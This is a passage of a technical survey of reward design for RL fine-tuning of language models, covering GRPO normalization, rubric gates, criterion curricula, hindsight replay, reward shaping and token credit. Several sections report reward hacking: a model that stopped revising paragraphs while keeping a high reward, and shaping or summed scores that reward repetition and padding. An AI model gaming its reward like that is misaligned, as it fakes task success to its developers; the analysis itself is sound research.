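A rejected group produces no update, but its prompt is used again later in training. On the fever rubric, the first test alone would reject about 43% of groups of eight, because none of their responses meets the urgent-care criterion. These groups provide no learning signal, just as under a hard gate. In accepted groups, R3 ranks all the responses, so the rubric does not guarantee a pass margin. A response that meets three of the five criteria but fails urgent care can satisfy the second test and still get the highest reward.

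Xu and colleagues tested the design on revising paragraphs of scientific papers, using a language model to compare the results with those of the untrained model.

| Training signal | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Rubric as reward | 55.9% |
| R3 alone | 57.8% |
| Equal mix of R3 and rubric reward | 54.6% |
| R3 with group rejection | 61.6% |
| R3 with group rejection and a filter for low-variance prompts | 63.7% |

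In the mixed version, the model stopped revising the paragraphs and still earned a high reward. R3 alone could cause the same collapse, since leaving the text unchanged was a safe way to make the reference answer probable. Xu and colleagues explain that with graded rubric scores, the model could still update on groups in which no response made a real revision, whereas the gate rejected those groups. The model also learned to meet the criteria without being rewarded for them directly, and the share it met on unseen prompts rose from 46.2% to 81.4%.

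### How dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a small credit

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$). If the totals are 0 and 2, the better response satisfies both rewards instead of one, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the difference.

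It follows that in an all-fail group, limiting partial credit to a small band doesn't limit its effect. In the running example, the tiered reward gives the eight failing responses 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the two best failures have an advantage of

$$\frac{0.20-0.15}{0.035}\approx+1.41,$$

the middle four have 0 and the two worst have −1.41. The equal-weight sum gives exactly the same advantages. A cap of 0.002 instead of 0.2 would change nothing, apart from the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator.

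The pass margin matters once a response in the group passes. If one of the two worst responses in the example had got urgent care right, it would earn 0.8 under the tiers and have an advantage of +2.62, while the seven failures would all have negative advantages. Under the sum, its advantage would be −0.21. The tiers therefore favour meeting the critical criterion in a group with a passing response, but they don't control how strongly all-fail groups train the model towards other behaviour.

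This pull can dominate, as an example shows. Suppose the model uses two styles equally often. The long style always meets the four easier criteria but never mentions urgent care, so it earns 0.2. The short style meets two of the easier criteria and gets urgent care right one time in five. It earns 0.8 when it gets urgent care right and 0.1 otherwise, for an average of 0.24. The short style therefore has the higher expected reward, and it is the only one that ever passes. The table gives the average push on the long style in groups of eight responses, which is the sum of the long responses' advantages divided by eight.

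| Reward and scaling | Push from all-fail groups | Push from other groups | Style that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, group's standard deviation | 0 | −0.116 | Short |
| Tiers, group's standard deviation | +0.198 | −0.073 | Long |
| Tiers, no division | +0.009 | −0.018 | Short |
| Tiers, batch's standard deviation | +0.050 | −0.097 | Short |
| Tiers, standard deviation of at least 0.1 | +0.093 | −0.073 | Long |
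| Tiers, standard deviation of at least 0.2 | +0.047 | −0.073 | Short |

With the usual division, the tiered reward trains the model towards the long style, which never passes, despite a pass margin of 0.4. As that style spreads, all-fail groups become more common. The example depends on the two styles competing. If meeting the easier criteria had no effect on urgent care, the model would just learn the easier criteria from the all-fail groups.

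The same cancellation applies to HERO, which multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward-model scores. The standard GRPO formula divides out that factor, so unless the reported gain from 69.4% to 73.2% on hard-to-check problems is due to chance, HERO must have applied the factor after normalization or omitted the division. The cancellation may also help explain why lower length weights had so little effect under GRPO, since the weight cancels when every answer in a group is wrong and only the lengths differ. However, Liu and colleagues filtered out uninformative groups, and the filter may have removed such cases.

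Small differences can also be meaningless. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call the enlargement of such differences "low-variance amplification" in *MDP-GRPO*. Xu and colleagues saw it in groups where no response meaningfully revised the paragraph but the advantages still differed clearly. They address this by filtering out low-variance prompts and keeping those on which the responses differ most.

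### Keeping small credits small

Omitting the division keeps the proportions that the designer chose, but the results are mixed. It helped in the web-search training of *Rufus-Air*, where a noisy judge gave partial credit. In a tool-use experiment by Liu and colleagues, a small model trained without the division formatted its output correctly 0% of the time, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO, though its accuracy was only about one point lower. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The model plausibly failed to learn the format because the division was no longer enlarging format differences in groups with equal correctness. A designer who omits the division therefore has to choose the reward scales more carefully.

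Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also preserves the proportions between groups, because every group gets the same divisor. This scaling keeps the overall step size steady if the rewards shrink or grow during training. Liu and colleagues use this kind of scaling as GDPO's last step and report that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

A floor replaces the divisor with

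$$\max(\sigma_{\text{group}},\,\sigma_{\min}).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ in Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' version of GRPO works the same way, but a value chosen only to prevent division by zero is far too small to matter here. A natural floor is the standard deviation of a group with exactly one pass, which is about 0.21 in the tiered example, with one response at 0.8 and seven near 0.15. A floor of 0.2 therefore hardly changes groups with a pass, but it reduces the advantage of the best failures in the running example from +1.41 to +0.25. The table shows that a floor of 0.1 is not enough.

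Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues use a fixed point of comparison instead. For $C$ criteria they calculate

$$\delta_i=2\sqrt C\,(r_i-0.5),$$

and mix it with the usual group advantage after limiting the size of both. Before that limit, the tiered rewards of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 give −1.34, −1.57 and −1.79. A failing band one-tenth as wide would give differences one-tenth as large, so the size of the partial credit matters again. All the failures are now negative, however, and the ordinary group advantage, which remains in the mix, still has the original problem. The full method improved the rate of meeting every constraint by up to 5.0% over GRPO with Llama-3.2-3B, but Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues used the fraction of constraints met as the reward, not tiers.

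### Normalizing each criterion separately

GDPO calculates a normalized advantage for each reward before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of ±1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71. On the tool-use task, GDPO raised the small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to continuous scores for image captions, because GRPO treats any two captions with the same total as equal, even if they have different strengths.

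Even with GDPO, some groups of responses with tied totals produce no learning signal. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, and state that GDPO produces nonzero advantages. Each reward's advantages are nonzero, but with equal weights the two sets are exact opposites and add up to zero.

Normalizing each rubric criterion separately restores the learning signal in any group where an all-or-nothing reward would give none, as long as scores on the individual criteria vary and don't cancel out. In the running example's all-fail group, suppose the four easier criteria have 7, 6, 6 and 5 passes out of eight. A response that meets all four gets $0.38+0.58+0.58+0.77=+2.31$. The urgent-care criterion contributes nothing because all eight responses fail it.

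Adding the advantages also lets easier criteria compensate for failing a critical one again. Suppose only one of the eight responses gets urgent care right, but it misses two easier criteria that 6 and 5 responses pass. It gains 2.65 for urgent care, but its total is only +0.58. A response that fails urgent care and meets everything else loses only 0.38 for that failure and totals +1.93. A response that is alone in failing the easiest criterion loses 2.65, as much as a lone success on urgent care gains. Increasing the weight of urgent care helps in this group but not in groups where every response fails it, because its term there is zero.

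Conditioning the four easier rewards on urgent care removes this compensation. In the same group, the response that gets urgent care right then totals +7.9, and each of the others totals −1.1. The condition has to cover every reward that could compensate. Ye and colleagues set only the writing-quality reward to zero when a caption is too long or too short, so the caption can still earn full credit for accuracy and coverage.

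But conditioning also removes the signal from all-fail groups again, because every easier reward in them becomes zero. If failing responses instead keep a fraction of each easier reward, separate normalization cancels that fraction in an all-fail group and restores the signal to full strength, just as GRPO cancels the width of a failing band. A tiered reward keeps a small signal in those groups if the advantage is not divided by the group's standard deviation, is scaled across the batch, or has a sufficiently high floor on its divisor.

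## Introducing criteria in stages and reusing failed samples

Partial credit permanently changes which responses earn a reward. A designer who wants to keep a strict rule can instead start with an easier version and apply the full rule once the model sometimes satisfies it. The designer can also keep the full rule throughout and try to get more training signal from the responses that fail.

### Adding criteria in stages

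A criterion curriculum starts with a few criteria, rewards a response only if it passes all of them, and adds the rest later. In the fever example, suppose the first stage covers the four easier criteria. Their joint pass rate is 0.30, so 94% of groups of eight are informative. If training raises the pass rate of each of the four to 0.95 and the designer then adds the urgent care criterion, the joint rate is 0.081 and 49% of groups are informative. If training starts with all five criteria instead, 22% of groups are informative at first.

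No ordering of the other four criteria can raise this share above the earlier ceiling of 57% while only one response in ten gets urgent care right. Training on urgent care alone reaches 57% at the first step. It also gives that criterion a stronger expected push, 0.09 by the earlier log-odds calculation, compared with 0.027 when all five criteria count. If a single rare criterion causes the lack of signal, it therefore seems better to introduce it first than last. However, a bare instruction to go to hospital might then earn the full reward, so training has to add the other four criteria before the model unlearns them.

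Starting with a few criteria works much better when a rubric has many moderately hard ones. Suppose twenty independent criteria each have a pass rate of 0.8, and each stage adds five of them once training has raised the pass rate of each earlier one to 0.95.

| Criteria in the rule | Joint pass rate at the start of the stage | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 90% |
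| 15 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 73% |

Without stages, training would start with 9% of groups informative.

### A curriculum of one to five constraints

Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tested a curriculum of this kind in *Instructions are all you need*. They had GPT-4o add five constraints, such as a word limit or a required format, to each of about 3,000 instructions. From each result they made five versions, with only the first constraint, the first two, and so on. They then trained several models with GRPO. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five instruction-following benchmarks.

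| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with the curriculum | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| CFBench | 36.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 49.1 | 45.5 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 27.0 | 25.1 |

Leaving out the curriculum removed between a third and all of the model's improvement. But the comparison does not show that the order of the stages matters. The run without the curriculum trained directly on the full instructions, skipping the versions with fewer than five constraints, which make up about four fifths of the instruction-following data. Mixing all five versions at random might have worked just as well.

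The reward was also the average score across constraints, so the experiment does not test a curriculum under an all-or-nothing rule. In a separate comparison with QwQ-32B as the judge, Ren and colleagues found that scoring each constraint beat all-or-nothing scoring by 1.0 to 5.3 points on three benchmarks. Those runs probably used the same curriculum. If so, partial credit still improved results when combined with the curriculum.

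The shorter versions also differ from rubric training in that they drop a constraint from both the instruction and the reward, so the model never learns to ignore a constraint that the instruction contains. In rubric training, a parent's question about a fever is worded the same at every stage. If the first stage leaves urgent care out of the rule, training rewards answers to that question that never mention urgent care.

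### Tightening a threshold

When the judge scores the critical criterion from 0 to 1, the designer can keep every criterion in the rule and start with a low pass threshold. Suppose half of all responses score at least 0.2 on urgent care, 30% at least 0.3 and 10% at least 0.5. With a gate on urgent care, 99% of groups of eight are then informative at a threshold of 0.2, 94% at 0.3 and 57% at 0.5. The designer raises the threshold to its final value as the model improves, much as one might raise the sharpness of a soft minimum.

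A low threshold provides signal about the critical criterion itself, unlike a first stage with only the easier criteria, so the 57% ceiling no longer applies. But vague advice temporarily counts as a pass. At a threshold of 0.2, a response that scores 0.25 on urgent care and is excellent otherwise can receive a higher reward than one that handles urgent care properly but is weaker elsewhere. The pass margin, measured against the final standard, can therefore be negative until the last step. Steps smaller than the variation in the judge's own scores have little effect, because many responses then cross the threshold by chance.

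A pass/fail judge has no threshold to lower, but the designer can split the criterion into parts. For example, urgent-care advice might have to include a warning sign, how soon to act and where to go. The rule could require any one of these at first, then any two, then all three.

### Habits from an early stage

As with partial credit, the answers that an early stage rewards can crowd out urgent-care advice, but here the loss does not affect the reward. Suppose the four easier criteria each reach 0.95 but the urgent-care rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Only 12% of groups are then informative when the second stage begins, about half as many as with no curriculum. In this example, the curriculum leaves fewer informative groups than no curriculum once the urgent-care rate drops below 0.037. The judge should therefore score every criterion from the first step, including those that do not yet count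 toward the reward.

If a new stage replaces the earlier criteria instead of adding to them, the model can forget how to meet the earlier ones without losing reward. Keeping the old criteria in the rule prevents this but lowers the joint pass rate.

### When to add the next criterion

One way to choose the moment is to compare the signal in the two stages. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only prompts in a middle band of pass rates, where the signal is strongest. The same reasoning applies to stages. Let $p$ be the joint pass rate on the current criteria and $q$ the pass rate on the next criterion among responses that pass the current ones. The variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$ now and $qp(1-qp)$ after the addition, and the two are equal when

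$$p=\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

Under the formula, a new criterion with a pass rate of 0.8 is added when the joint rate on the existing criteria reaches 0.56. Urgent care, with a pass rate of 0.1, is added only when the joint rate on the other four reaches 0.91, or about 0.98 for each. The formula delays the criterion that passes least often the longest because it measures only the amount of signal, not what the signal is about.

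For a critical criterion, it makes more sense to compare the next stage's share of informative groups with the highest share that training on the easier criteria alone could produce. At 0.95 on each easier criterion, adding urgent care would make 49% of groups informative. Waiting until the formula's switching point would raise that to 53%, and waiting longer could not raise it above 57% unless urgent care itself improved. Further training on the easier criteria would therefore mostly delay the next stage.

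### Replaying a failure as a success

A curriculum makes the task easier before the model responds. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier afterwards, using a method called Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR). Suppose an instruction asks for two paragraphs, in capital letters, with no commas, and a response breaks only the comma rule. HiR deletes that rule from the instruction and pairs the same response with the shorter version, so the response earns a reward of 1. The idea comes from an older technique that relabels a failed attempt with the goal it happened to reach.

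Training also uses the original pair, with a reward of 0. Because HiR builds on REINFORCE++, which uses a batch-wide baseline, the original pair can get a negative advantage even in a group where every response fails. The update then makes the response less likely under the full instruction and more likely under the shortened one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this contrast helps the model identify which constraint it missed.

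For each instruction, HiR samples six responses and replays two failures. It chooses those with the highest score

$$F(y)=F_{\text{div}}(y)+\lambda F_{\text{int}}(y),\qquad \lambda=2\times1.05^{\,s}.$$

$F_{\text{div}}$ is the response's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing it. $F_{\text{int}}$ is the fraction of constraints met, and $s$ is the training step. With five constraints, meeting one more adds 0.4 to the score at the start, 4.6 after 50 steps and 53 after 100. The published formula sums entropy over all tokens, so a long response can easily have a total in the tens. Early selection therefore depends almost entirely on entropy and favors long responses, while later selection favors responses that met nearly all the constraints.

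The researchers trained three models on 16,000 instructions with more than five constraints each, and counted a test response as correct only if it met every constraint. Averaging the published scores over the seven benchmarks gives:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Fraction of constraints met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
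| HiR, replaying random responses | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| HiR | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

HiR beat both ordinary rewards in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Replaying randomly selected responses produced between half and three quarters of HiR's lead over the fractional reward, so replay seems to matter more than the selection schedule. The same language model judged the subjective constraints in training and in the tests, which may have inflated the scores of all the trained models.

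### Why HiR does not suit a safety veto

HiR assumes that a constraint matters only because the user asked for it. That is true of a request to avoid commas, but a dangerous dose is dangerous whether or not the instruction mentions doses. If HiR deletes a line forbidding dangerous doses from the instruction, training rewards the dangerous response to what looks like an ordinary question from a parent, and the model would learn to be safe only when the request includes such a line.

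The problem is worse because rubric criteria often do not appear in the prompt. The parent never asks for clear advice on urgent care, so the prompt contains no such request to delete. The "shortened" prompt is identical to the original, and the same response earns 0 in one copy and 1 in the other.

A safer version would replay only responses that pass every critical criterion, and would delete only non-critical constraints stated in the prompt. A response that gives correct urgent-care advice but omits fluids could then succeed under a prompt that does not ask about fluids. With a pass rate of 0.1 on urgent care, about 47% of groups of six would contain at least one response that passes that criterion. The other groups would have nothing to replay, and HiR cannot create correct urgent-care advice that the model did not write.

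### Sampling methods that save computation

Many remedies for silent groups improve efficiency without giving the model new information about the criterion it failed. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one mathematics run with groups of eight, 59% of the steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training.

*DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group in which all responses pass or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full of informative groups. Each batch then has the same number of them, which makes its gradient less noisy, and in the paper's own tests the system reached the same performance faster. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra samples require more computation. For the fever rubric under an all-or-nothing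 reward, dynamic sampling doesn't make a complete pass any more likely, so filling a batch of 64 informative groups takes about 294 groups, or 2,350 responses.

Predicting which prompts will be uninformative avoids generating those samples. Yu and colleagues describe GRESO, a method that skips such prompts based on their past rewards. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects prompts using an entropy score calculated from the prompt itself. Prediction works well if some prompts are hopeless and others are not. When every prompt has the same low pass rate, past all-fail groups are mostly bad luck. At the fever rubric's rate, 48% of prompts would produce three all-fail groups in a row, and a simple filter that dropped them would discard prompts no worse than the rest.

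Changing how the model samples, by contrast, can produce a success that ordinary sampling would have missed. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to its history, to recover signal from prompts that no longer provide any. It reports better results on several mathematics benchmarks. However, more variety does not guarantee a success, as Razin and colleagues found with higher temperatures.

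### Advantages without reward differences

Another approach gives silent groups an advantage based on something other than the reward. *No Prompt Left Behind* presents RL-ZVP, which calculates a separate advantage for each token from its entropy. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, LENS, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it.

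These methods produce updates even in silent groups. Under plain GRPO, the drift penalty dominates the updates from such groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts.

But entropy does not depend on the rubric. The choice between "water" and "fluids" can have as much entropy as a word choice that decides whether the answer mentions a hospital. So when all eight responses in a group fail the urgent-care criterion, RL-ZVP cannot identify the missing advice. LENS at least makes a confidently repeated mistake less likely, which might help with a critical criterion, but it does not show what the model should write instead.

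*Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes a similar objection and replaces entropy with an estimate of whether each token is correct. When training used only groups with zero advantage, this estimate beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. This result supports looking for a signal more closely related to correctness, but an estimate from the model itself is useful only where the model can already recognize a correct answer to some degree.

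### Reward-conditioned sampling

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, create variation within a group by asking for it. They first train a model on successful and failed examples, each with a marker for high or low reward in the prompt. During reinforcement learning they give the responses in a group different markers, and in use they always ask for high reward. If a share $p$ of responses get the high marker and the two markers lead to average rewards that differ by $\epsilon$, the expected variance within a group of $G$ is at least

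$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2.$$

The guarantee is vacuous if the model fails under both markers, since $\epsilon$ is then zero. The added variance is also not necessarily useful. If every high-marker response succeeds and every low-marker response fails, rewards in the group vary widely, but the model has nothing left to learn about succeeding under the high marker. Without division by the standard deviation, the low-marker responses affect the update from the high-marker responses only through the baseline, which changes the update's noise but not its average direction.

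The experiments used an all-or-nothing reward for tasks in which a model calls software functions over several turns.

| First stage, then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training, GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Ordinary supervised training, conditioned GRPO | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Mixed-quality training, GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Mixed-quality training, conditioned GRPO | 85.00% | 48.75% |

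Most of the gain came from the first stage. With mixed-quality training and plain GRPO, Qwen gained 25 of the 36 points and Llama 11 of the 14. Conditioning did not help models that had not seen the markers in the first stage. The percentages are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests a test of only 80 tasks. Llama's last gain of 2.5 points would then be two tasks. Late in Qwen's training, the gap between the best and worst advantage in a group was nearly the same with conditioning (3.58) as without (3.46), so greater spread may not explain the improvement.

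### Supervised warm starts

A correct example gives the model information that eight failed samples cannot. In an early demonstration that a few examples might be enough, Razin and colleagues gave a model a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA, with labels for only 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual training steps. The final reward was 96% of what a full supervised phase achieved. The short phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no reward spread.

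They explain the advantage with a simplified linear model. If $\sigma$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised learning needs time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\sigma)$. When successes are rare, $\sigma^2$ is roughly proportional to the pass rate, so a tenfold drop in the pass rate makes reinforcement learning take about ten times longer but adds only a constant to the supervised bound. The 96% figure comes from a small model that often did not understand the task, so it may overstate how much a few labels would help a modern model with a single unwanted behavior.

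For the fever rubric, the examples would be expert answers with clear advice on urgent care. If they raised the pass rate on the urgent-care criterion from 0.1 to 0.4 and left the other criteria's pass rates unchanged, the share of informative groups would rise from 22% to 64% under the same all-or-nothing reward.

Zhong and colleagues warn that training only on perfect examples can make responses so similar that their rewards no longer differ. Their proof covers the case in which every response reproduces the correct example, where the model has already succeeded and needs no further signal. The warning matters more for new prompts, where a model whose responses have become too similar may make the same mistake in all eight of them.

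Recent methods use correct examples during reinforcement learning instead of only before it. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) has a stronger model write correct answers in advance and adds a supervised loss on them only for prompts where every response fails. This loss is equivalent to giving every token of the stronger model's answer an advantage of 1, so prompts that would otherwise provide no learning signal move the model toward a correct answer.

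Such help does not always beat methods without a teacher. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* compared RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which trains on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions, in two small models. ReLIFT did better on questions about images, and RL-ZVP did better on text and video, with differences of 0.4 to 1.1 points. These are averages over many kinds of question. A teacher's examples should have a larger advantage over RL-ZVP on a single criterion that the model almost never meets, because entropy does not show what the criterion requires.

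## Shaping rewards and credit within a response

When a designer has no worked examples, failed responses can still help train the model, because an answer that mishandles urgent care usually contains some good sentences. GRPO can't credit those sentences separately, since it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues trace this to two simplifications: the reward comes only at the end, and the baseline is one average for the whole prompt instead of an estimate that changes as the text grows. Several methods drop one or both simplifications and give different parts of a response different credit.

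### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress, but a carelessly chosen bonus can change which behavior earns the most reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A bonus for every sentence about urgent care would similarly reward repetition.

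Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by rewarding changes in a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that the designer assigns to every state $s$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns the extra reward

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, riding in a circle ends at the potential where it began, so the bonuses add up to zero.

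Over a whole response, the sum telescopes, because every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so nothing the model writes can change it. If the potential is zero at the end, shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

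Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that shaping can favor the wrong ending when the final potential isn't zero. In one example, one ending earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.1, the shaped reward is higher for the ending that earns nothing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires the final potential to be zero, and the shaping term to use the same discount as the return.

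Some recent methods for language models don't meet these conditions. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on the length of each reasoning segment, to favor shorter reasoning. If the final reward is undiscounted, a segment with discount $\gamma_k$ lowers the total reward by $1-\gamma_k$ times the potential it reaches, so shaping can change which response is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses bonuses that do not come from a potential and claims no guarantee for them. According to the paper, even a one-time milestone bonus can change which behavior earns the most reward, and a bonus at every step can favor longer episodes.

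### Why shaping cancels within a group

Suppose the potential in the fever example is 0.2 for each criterion met so far, with no discounting and a reset to zero at the end. A response that meets only the four easier criteria earns 0.2 four times and loses 0.8 at the end, for a total of 0. A complete response earns 0.2 five times, loses 1 at the end and receives the all-or-nothing reward of 1, for a total of 1. Both totals are the same without shaping.

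The same holds for any potential that ends at zero. Each response's total becomes $R_i-\Phi(s_0)$, and all responses to one prompt share the same $\Phi(s_0)$. Subtracting the group average removes it:

$$\big(R_i-\Phi(s_0)\big)-\frac1G\sum_j\big(R_j-\Phi(s_0)\big)=R_i-\bar R.$$

Eight failures that tied before shaping still tie, so potential-based shaping adds no signal when GRPO compares whole responses.

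Keeping the potential at the end does distinguish between failing responses, but this amounts to giving partial credit. If the end potential is $c$ times the fraction of criteria met, and the original reward is the hard gate, the worst acceptable response earns $0.2+0.2c$ and the best unacceptable one earns $0.8c$. The pass margin is $0.2-0.6c$, which is positive only if $c$ is below one third. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a very small $c$ has its full effect in a group where every response fails.

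Shaping helps a learner that updates from individual steps. Such a learner usually has a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from each state. If the critic starts at zero everywhere, covering fluids immediately counts as +0.2, and stopping without urgent-care advice counts as −0.8, even if all eight responses fail. Early in training, the learner can therefore reinforce sentences in a failing response, even though they add nothing to the response's total reward.

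Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Shaping thus gives the value estimates a head start, but GRPO has no value estimates. How much shaping helps depends on the potential. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the best return achievable from each state. Under an all-or-nothing reward, that return is the highest achievable chance that the finished response will pass every check.

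Shaping helps less when a policy gradient uses the full remaining return. The shaping rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the token the model generates next, so they act as a baseline and leave the average update unchanged.

Designers often want to learn the potential too. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy trains. Grześ is less concerned and cites earlier work that allows the potential to change under mild conditions.

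### Tracing each criterion to its tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) restores signal to all-fail groups by finding the words responsible for each verdict. It trains a separate model, the discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to a criterion. A strong language model marked the relevant text in the discriminator's training data. To include failures in that data, the researchers had a model rewrite good responses just enough to break a constraint, and they generated other responses from prompts that omitted the constraint.

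During training, a judge or a program first decides whether response $i$ meets criterion $k$. Each token then gets its relevance $p_t$ as a reward if the response passes and $-p_t$ if it fails. The method normalizes these rewards over the tokens of that one response, averages them over the criteria, and adds half the result to the usual advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{response}}+0.5\cdot\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\frac{r_{k,t}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}.$$

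When every response in a group has an all-or-nothing score of 0, the first term is zero and the second usually isn't. Suppose a failing answer to the fever prompt has 100 tokens. Fluids, temperature and the child's age each take up a good ten-token sentence, and the plain-language criterion applies equally to every token. The answer either includes ten tokens of vague advice on urgent care or doesn't mention it. If the discriminator gives relevant tokens 1 and all others 0, the advantages are:

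| Tokens | Vague urgent-care advice | No urgent-care advice |
|---|---|---|
| Three good sentences | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Urgent-care sentence | −0.40 | none |
| Remaining text | −0.07 | −0.10 |

So parts of a response can be reinforced even when the response fails the critical criterion. The token-level advantages sum to zero over the response, so they shift probability between its parts without crediting it as a whole. If another response in the group of eight passes everything, each failing response also gets −0.38, which leaves the three good sentences in the left column at −0.11.

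The table also shows a weakness with omissions. Training makes the vague sentence less likely, but an answer that skips urgent care has no token to penalize, so the model could learn to leave the subject out. The method is better suited to a veto, where the forbidden feature appears in the text. In one of the paper's examples, relevance peaks at the forbidden word "ride".

The researchers trained three models on the 16,000 instructions used for HiR. Averaging the published scores on IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and *AdvancedIF*, using complete success where a benchmark also has a score for single constraints, gives:

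| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 44.0 | 40.3 |
| Fraction of constraints met | 59.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 59.4 | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| Fraction plus token credit | 60.9 | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| All-or-nothing plus token credit | 61.0 | 54.7 | 53.1 |

Token credit helped every model under both rewards. It helped more with the fractional reward, even though that reward leaves far fewer groups with no learning signal. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from more precise credit rather than from getting a signal from groups where every response fails. Part of the largest gain comes from a Llama run that became unstable with the fractional reward.

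The benefit depends on the discriminator's quality. With random token weights, Qwen3-4B's score on IFEval fell from 83.0 under the plain all-or-nothing reward to 70.4. With a discriminator trained on cruder labels, its four-benchmark average was 59.3, no better than the average without token credit. Normalizing across all responses in a group instead of within each one lowered the average to 58.4, which the researchers attribute to long responses dominating the calculation. The discriminator adds 8.5% to computing time.

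### Adding step scores or taking their minimum

In mathematics, a step grader (usually called a process reward model) scores each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied how to turn those scores into credit. Standard reinforcement learning gives each step the sum of all scores from that step on. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the lowest score, and gives later steps zero:

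$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w,\end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the worst step. With four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the returns are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum return | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Minimum return | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding another step with a score of 0.9 at the beginning raises the sum from 2.8 to 3.7 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Summing the scores therefore rewards padding and lets good steps make up for the bad one.

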